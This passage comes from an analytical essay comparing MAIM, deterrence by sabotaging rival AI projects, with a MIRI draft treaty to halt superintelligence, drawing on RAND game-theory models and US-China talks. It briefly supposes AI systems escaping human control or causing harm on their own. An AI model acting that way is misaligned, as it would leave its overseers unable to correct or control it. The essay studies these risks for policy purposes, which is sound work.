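| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line. | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond. |
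| The victim can see an attack coming. | A project may be hidden, or its danger hard to judge. |
| The victim knows who attacked. | AI could imitate another state's methods or attack with no clear operator. |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate. | Nobody knows whether defences would survive advanced AI attacks. |
| Retaliation almost certainly gets through. | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move a project. |
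| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves. | AI systems may escape human control. |
| Both sides understand the situation. | Governments do not yet operate on these principles. |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is preemption, not retaliation. This deals with two of the seven points, attribution and the need to survive a first strike. But preemption needs good visibility even more than retaliation does, because a state that preempts is acting on a guess about the future rather than responding to an attack it knows has happened.

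Mazarr thinks MAIM's reliance on preemption is itself the danger. He objects that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction by using first strikes to keep order.

### The hair-trigger charge

In their 2025 critique, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that each side would watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity. Since neither could tell when the critical moment had arrived, the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack. A rival that waits for better evidence may therefore lose its chance to act, which gives it a reason to attack early on weak evidence.

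Hendrycks and Khoja agree that premature attacks and misjudgements are real dangers, but attribute them to the race for superintelligence. They argue that rivals would fear each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that without it they would have no agreed ladder of responses or talks about red lines. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes a race without MAIM would be peaceful. *Against racing to AGI* likewise finds a risk of nuclear escalation on both paths, and does not settle which risk is greater. The reply is weaker against Mazarr, who wants the United States and China to renounce attacks on each other's AI projects.

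Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can be useful even when it fails to stop a race. A rival determined to build superintelligence no matter what may choose a less dangerous method if other states tie their threats to an intelligence recursion. It will also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it protects its projects and refuses to negotiate even as the sabotage grows more severe, other states will know that its intentions are hostile and can consider stronger measures.

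The first two effects are plausible even if deterrence is weak. The third depends on each side reading the other's signals correctly. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation proves little, but sabotage would be even harder to read. A state might also protect its data centres simply because someone keeps sabotaging them.

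### When would a state attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines three ways the pursuit of AGI could lead to preventive war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

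The analysis turns on four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the RAND study:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a state expects;
- how well the available ways of preventing it would work;
- what those measures would cost;
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including later demands backed by the rival's new strength.

MAIM is mainly about a state that is behind and threatens to stop the leader. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that a leader that already has AGI and sees a rival about to catch up may be more likely to start a war. An American attack on a Chinese project would then be more likely than the Chinese attack considered in most discussions of MAIM, at least while the United States is ahead.

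According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. The dilemma is especially serious for MAIM, because leaders won't make or respect the threat of sabotage unless they hold these beliefs. In 2026 Mazarr thought neither the American nor the Chinese government held them. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. As long as that is true, both war over AI and deterrence through MAIM are less likely.

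### Would protecting AI projects make war less likely?

*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to leave their AI projects vulnerable, but several RAND researchers recommend protecting them. According to the passages Clark quotes, dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres would make a preventive attack harder, because AGI development would no longer depend on a few vulnerable sites.

Mazarr builds on this idea in a broader strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI progress and accidents, and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The main element is resilience, which includes protecting the AI industry by dispersing, concealing, defending and duplicating its facilities. It also includes preparing society as a whole, with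 stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for working through disruption. The aim is to preserve enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack, even with the help of superintelligence.

The strategy suits the future that Mazarr expects, in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would need testing and new weapons would need building, so no single moment would give one state complete dominance. He worries more about a growing number of separate dangers, such as engineered pathogens or AI systems that cause harm on their own. METR's measurements in 2026 support his expectation of small steps, but they also show the pace of progress doubling. A rival may fear small steps as much as a sudden leap if they come quickly enough.

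Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on a forecast. It combines a more resilient AI industry with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is for the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it.

The main reason to fear hardening is that it could leave rivals with only missile strikes to threaten, as *Against racing to AGI* warns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the security of leading AI projects to rise, partly because developers could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix software flaws. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. This could happen even if no government chose a policy of hardening, since companies have their own reasons to keep intruders out. A rival left with only missiles might then hit the wrong data centre if the builder had begun to hide its work.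 The concealment in Mazarr's plan would make such a mistake more likely, unless his pledges and better intelligence made up for it.

Both sides of the debate cite the Cold War, but protecting a data centre is different from protecting a missile submarine. Protecting a submarine deters attack by preserving its owner's ability to retaliate. A data centre may house the project that a rival fears most, so protecting it will reassure the rival only if the rival does not expect that project to produce a superintelligence.

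The wider parts of the resilience agenda avoid this problem. A state can secure its power grid, hospitals and nuclear command without making its AI projects harder to stop. These measures make the state harder to dominate, so it has less to fear from staying out of the race, and a rival would gain less by winning it.

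## How does MAIM compare with a negotiated treaty?

A halt treaty would ban or suspend AI development beyond a set limit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject one form of it, a voluntary moratorium in which the great powers all stop once tests find that an AI has a dangerous ability, such as hacking or operating autonomously. They argue that armed forces want those abilities, so such a finding would give a government a reason to continue. Even if governments signed a treaty, they would have no way to verify compliance, and each would continue for fear that others were working in secret. Without the threat of force, some states would break the treaty and start an intelligence recursion.

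The points about checking and force are good objections to a treaty that is only a promise, but a treaty can provide for both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that does so in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, where Abecassis had published his criticism of MAIM seven months earlier.

The point about armed forces is harder to answer, because it applies to any treaty. The historical record is mixed. Scher and colleagues note that the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and that the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed in 1991 to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Their armed forces had wanted those weapons too, but ships and warheads are fairly easy to count. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India,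 Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has lived with those exceptions, whereas a single exception could be enough to make a ban on superintelligence fail.

### Proposals for a halt

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, so companies had already exceeded this limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. A cluster just under this size, running at half its top speed, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

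The draft also bans research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

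A state suspected of a breach would have five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to open a site once the coalition's council called for an inspection. Sanctions and similar pressure would come next, except in an emergency. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its hardware, and the other members would have promised not to retaliate against a measured response. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

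Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a blunter proposal in TIME magazine in 2023. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had never signed, as Abecassis recounts in his essay for MIRI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still hold that a ban needs monitoring and strict enforcement, as they write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

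Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity, and that states could monitor and enforce a ban. A reader commenting at Persuasion called it naive to think a ban could be enforced, partly because a harmful AI might not need the largest facilities. The MIRI draft restricts research for much the same reason.

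### MAIM and a treaty side by side

Abecassis also suggested an option between the two, in which states keep the threat of sabotage but draw the red line much earlier. The table compares it with MAIM and the MIRI draft.

| | MAIM | Earlier red line | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | A bid for dominance, above all through an intelligence recursion | Advanced chip production, or computing power concentrated beyond a limit | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that advances AI |
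| When the line is crossed | When a rival sees a threat to its survival | When a factory or data centre passes the limit | When someone exceeds the limit, does banned research or hides chips |
| Who judges | Each state for itself | Each state for itself | A council led by the United States and China, though members can act alone |
| How states check | Espionage, then agreed inspections | Monitoring of chip factories and data centres | Inspectors, chip tracking, interviews and espionage |
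| What follows a breach | Sabotage of rising severity | Sabotage of rising severity | Questions and sanctions, then sabotage or strikes |
| Ordinary AI use | Continues, with better models | Loses some future benefits | Continues with existing models, in monitored buildings |
| How it ends | A slow recursion that several states supervise | Left open | A jointly monitored project, after years of proven progress on safety |

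In a dispute between the United States and China, the draft treaty would work much like MAIM, although both powers would know the exact limit and where most of the chips were. The two countries are the first members of the treaty's council, which can order a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice) only if both agree. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors would already be at declared sites, but each power would depend on its own spies to find a hidden one, as it would under MAIM. If it found one, it could attack on its own judgement, and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

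The rule on ordinary use may also be out of date. The draft controls AI training much more tightly than AI use, and Scher and colleagues warn that this works only if the halt comes early. Once someone has trained an AI that can automate much of AI research, they say, states must also control its use, with more invasive checks. Given the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic in 2026, a treaty signed now would probably need some of those checks. Its inspectors would then have to distinguish AI research from customer service inside a running data centre, the same problem that makes a recursion such a difficult red line.

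### Would an earlier red line be easier to defend?

Drawing the line at chip factories or large data centres has the advantage that both are hard to hide. A state that stayed behind the line would also be years away from superintelligence instead of months, so its rivals would not have to act quickly. MIRI's essay describes this as a move from deterring the last stage of AI development to deterring advanced AI altogether, which would delay some of the technology's benefits.

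This line would be hard to enforce because the leading states have already built what it would forbid. A threat can more easily discourage a state from starting a secret project than make it close factories and data centres that its economy relies on. A rival that attacked them would be attacking ordinary commerce, and its claim to self-defence would be much weaker than if it had acted to stop a recursion. The line would be more credible if it covered only new construction, but the existing chips would then stay in use. Abecassis suggests that states might offer inducements, such as a share in the benefits of AI, as well as threats. That would help, but states would have to negotiate who got what, and the result would be close to a treaty.

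### How far do the two approaches converge?

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that rivals are unlikely to agree to a halt without a way to detect violations and stop them, and they see MAIM as the means of getting one. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and include the right to sabotage in their draft treaty. Both groups want inspections, oppose hidden data centres and expect superintelligence to come eventually from a project that several states oversee. The draft treaty also forbids members to conceal their activities from each other's satellites, a rule that would also suit MAIM.

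Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not hurry to set up verification without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage gives them one. Scher and colleagues instead expect the reason to be fear of superintelligence itself, once leaders understand the danger. They admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025, but MAIM also depends on leaders being worried.

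MAIM and the draft treaty also differ on how much AI progress to allow in the meantime. Under MAIM, companies can keep improving their models until a rival feels threatened, whereas the treaty would stop them at once. People who expect the next few generations of AI to be useful and controllable will think the treaty gives up a great deal, while those who think nobody can tell which generation will be the dangerous one will think MAIM stops progress too late.

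The most important difference may be consent. A state sabotaged under MAIM has agreed to nothing and may treat the sabotage as an act of war, whereas under the treaty it would have accepted the limit, and the penalty for breaking it, in advance. That should make a small attack less likely to turn into a large war, though nobody knows whether a nuclear power would keep a promise not to retaliate once missiles had hit its territory. The precedents in the draft, which include the Stuxnet worm, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, don't settle this because they all involve strong states acting against weaker ones. They make it easier to believe that the coalition would punish an outsider than that China would punish the United States.

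### When does mutual restraint pay?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, ask when two rivals would both hold back. In their model, each country chooses either a careful pace or a fast one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either chooses the fast pace, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a fast one. If its rival is careful, a country that speeds up therefore gains

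(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c

If the result is positive, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If the result is negative, neither wants to speed up as long as it trusts the other to stay careful. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, the first part of the formula is 20, so the countries race if the shared cost is 10 but can hold back if it is 30.

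Of the terms in the formula, advocates of MAIM emphasize A − B, the gap between dominating and being dominated, because a large gap pushes countries towards a race. Treaty advocates are more concerned with c, since no lead is worth having if c is the extinction of humanity.

Abraham and colleagues do not model sabotage, but it is easy to add to their model. If rivals can hold back a fast project, a careful country's chance of winning, x, rises. Raising x from 0.25 to 0.40 in the example cuts the gain from speeding up to 8, which is less than a cost of 10, so the threat of sabotage can make restraint possible where it was not before. This threat would work best combined with verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each country see that the other is being careful.

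Even when c is enormous, a country in this model will race if it expects its rival to. The rival's racing already endangers everyone, so holding back would only lower the country's own chance of winning. This result assumes that one racing country creates all the danger. If a second added more danger, worth more than 20 in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

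*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead assumes that the risk falls on the unsafe developer itself. When developers can only be always safe or always unsafe, both choose to be unsafe if the chance of losing everything is below about 51.5 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe, and above 92.1 per cent it is stable only for both to be safe. These percentages depend on the model's payoffs and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. The contrast with the RAND model matters more, because a country that fears only for its own project can decide to be careful by itself, while one that fears a shared catastrophe also needs to know what its rival is doing. Superintelligence looks more like the second case, so convincing leaders of the danger would not be enough without verification.

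Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between racing and a careful pace until one of them builds AGI. If one country speeds up, the others can punish it by racing from then on. This threat works best when AGI seems far off and the careful pace benefits them more in the meantime. If AGI might arrive in the next round, there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. States that wait to negotiate until a recursion is a year away will have lost much of this leverage.

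The RAND model compares slower and faster development, and in both cases someone eventually builds AGI. A halt would require more of both countries than slowing down, because they would also have to give up the benefits of AGI for as long as the halt lasted.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A leading state might try to avoid both sabotage and a treaty by promising not to abuse its power. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such promises. Patell and Guest (2026) examine them more closely in *Demonstrating Restraint*, using the example of an American promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. They identify two obstacles. First, the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when the penalties that now restrain the United States may no longer matter to it. Second, intentions change, because voters replace governments and power can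 make the same leaders more ambitious.

The usual remedy in international relations is a costly signal, an action that only a sincere state would be willing to take. It works badly here because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is dominant, so it would take the same action and break its word later. Public promises have a similar weakness, because a dominant state need not care much about its reputation. Patell and Guest see more hope in deposits that a state would forfeit if it broke its promise, but the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination.

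A stronger option is to make abuse impossible, for example by building AIs that can't design decisive weapons or that refuse to. Rivals would need proof that every American AI had these limits, including any they didn't know about, and that none would help build a successor without them. To provide that proof, the United States might have to let others track large amounts of its computing power, as a halt treaty would require.

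Patell and Guest see some hope because rivals may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or that the United States would achieve it first or want to use it. A modest reassurance could then be enough to keep them from starting a war. But a promise will reassure leaders less the more firmly they believe MAIM's premises.

A halt treaty partly avoids the first obstacle, because states would have to keep their promise while their rivals can still punish them for breaking it. It does not avoid the second, since a new government could withdraw. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or they could move important AI facilities to third countries, which could confiscate them if either power withdrew.

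### Where governments stand

By September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI during Xi's three-day visit to the White House that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Axios reported that the United States then announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents.

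Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, that would rule out a fully autonomous recursion, but it sets no limit that either side could check.

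None of these statements endorses MAIM or a halt, but a dialogue and an incident channel would be useful under either. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to a treaty that begins with similar steps, such as joint declarations and secure lines of communication, and reaches binding limits only in its third and fourth stages. MAIM requires the two governments to explain what they would regard as a threat, and the dialogue and channel would give them a place to do so.
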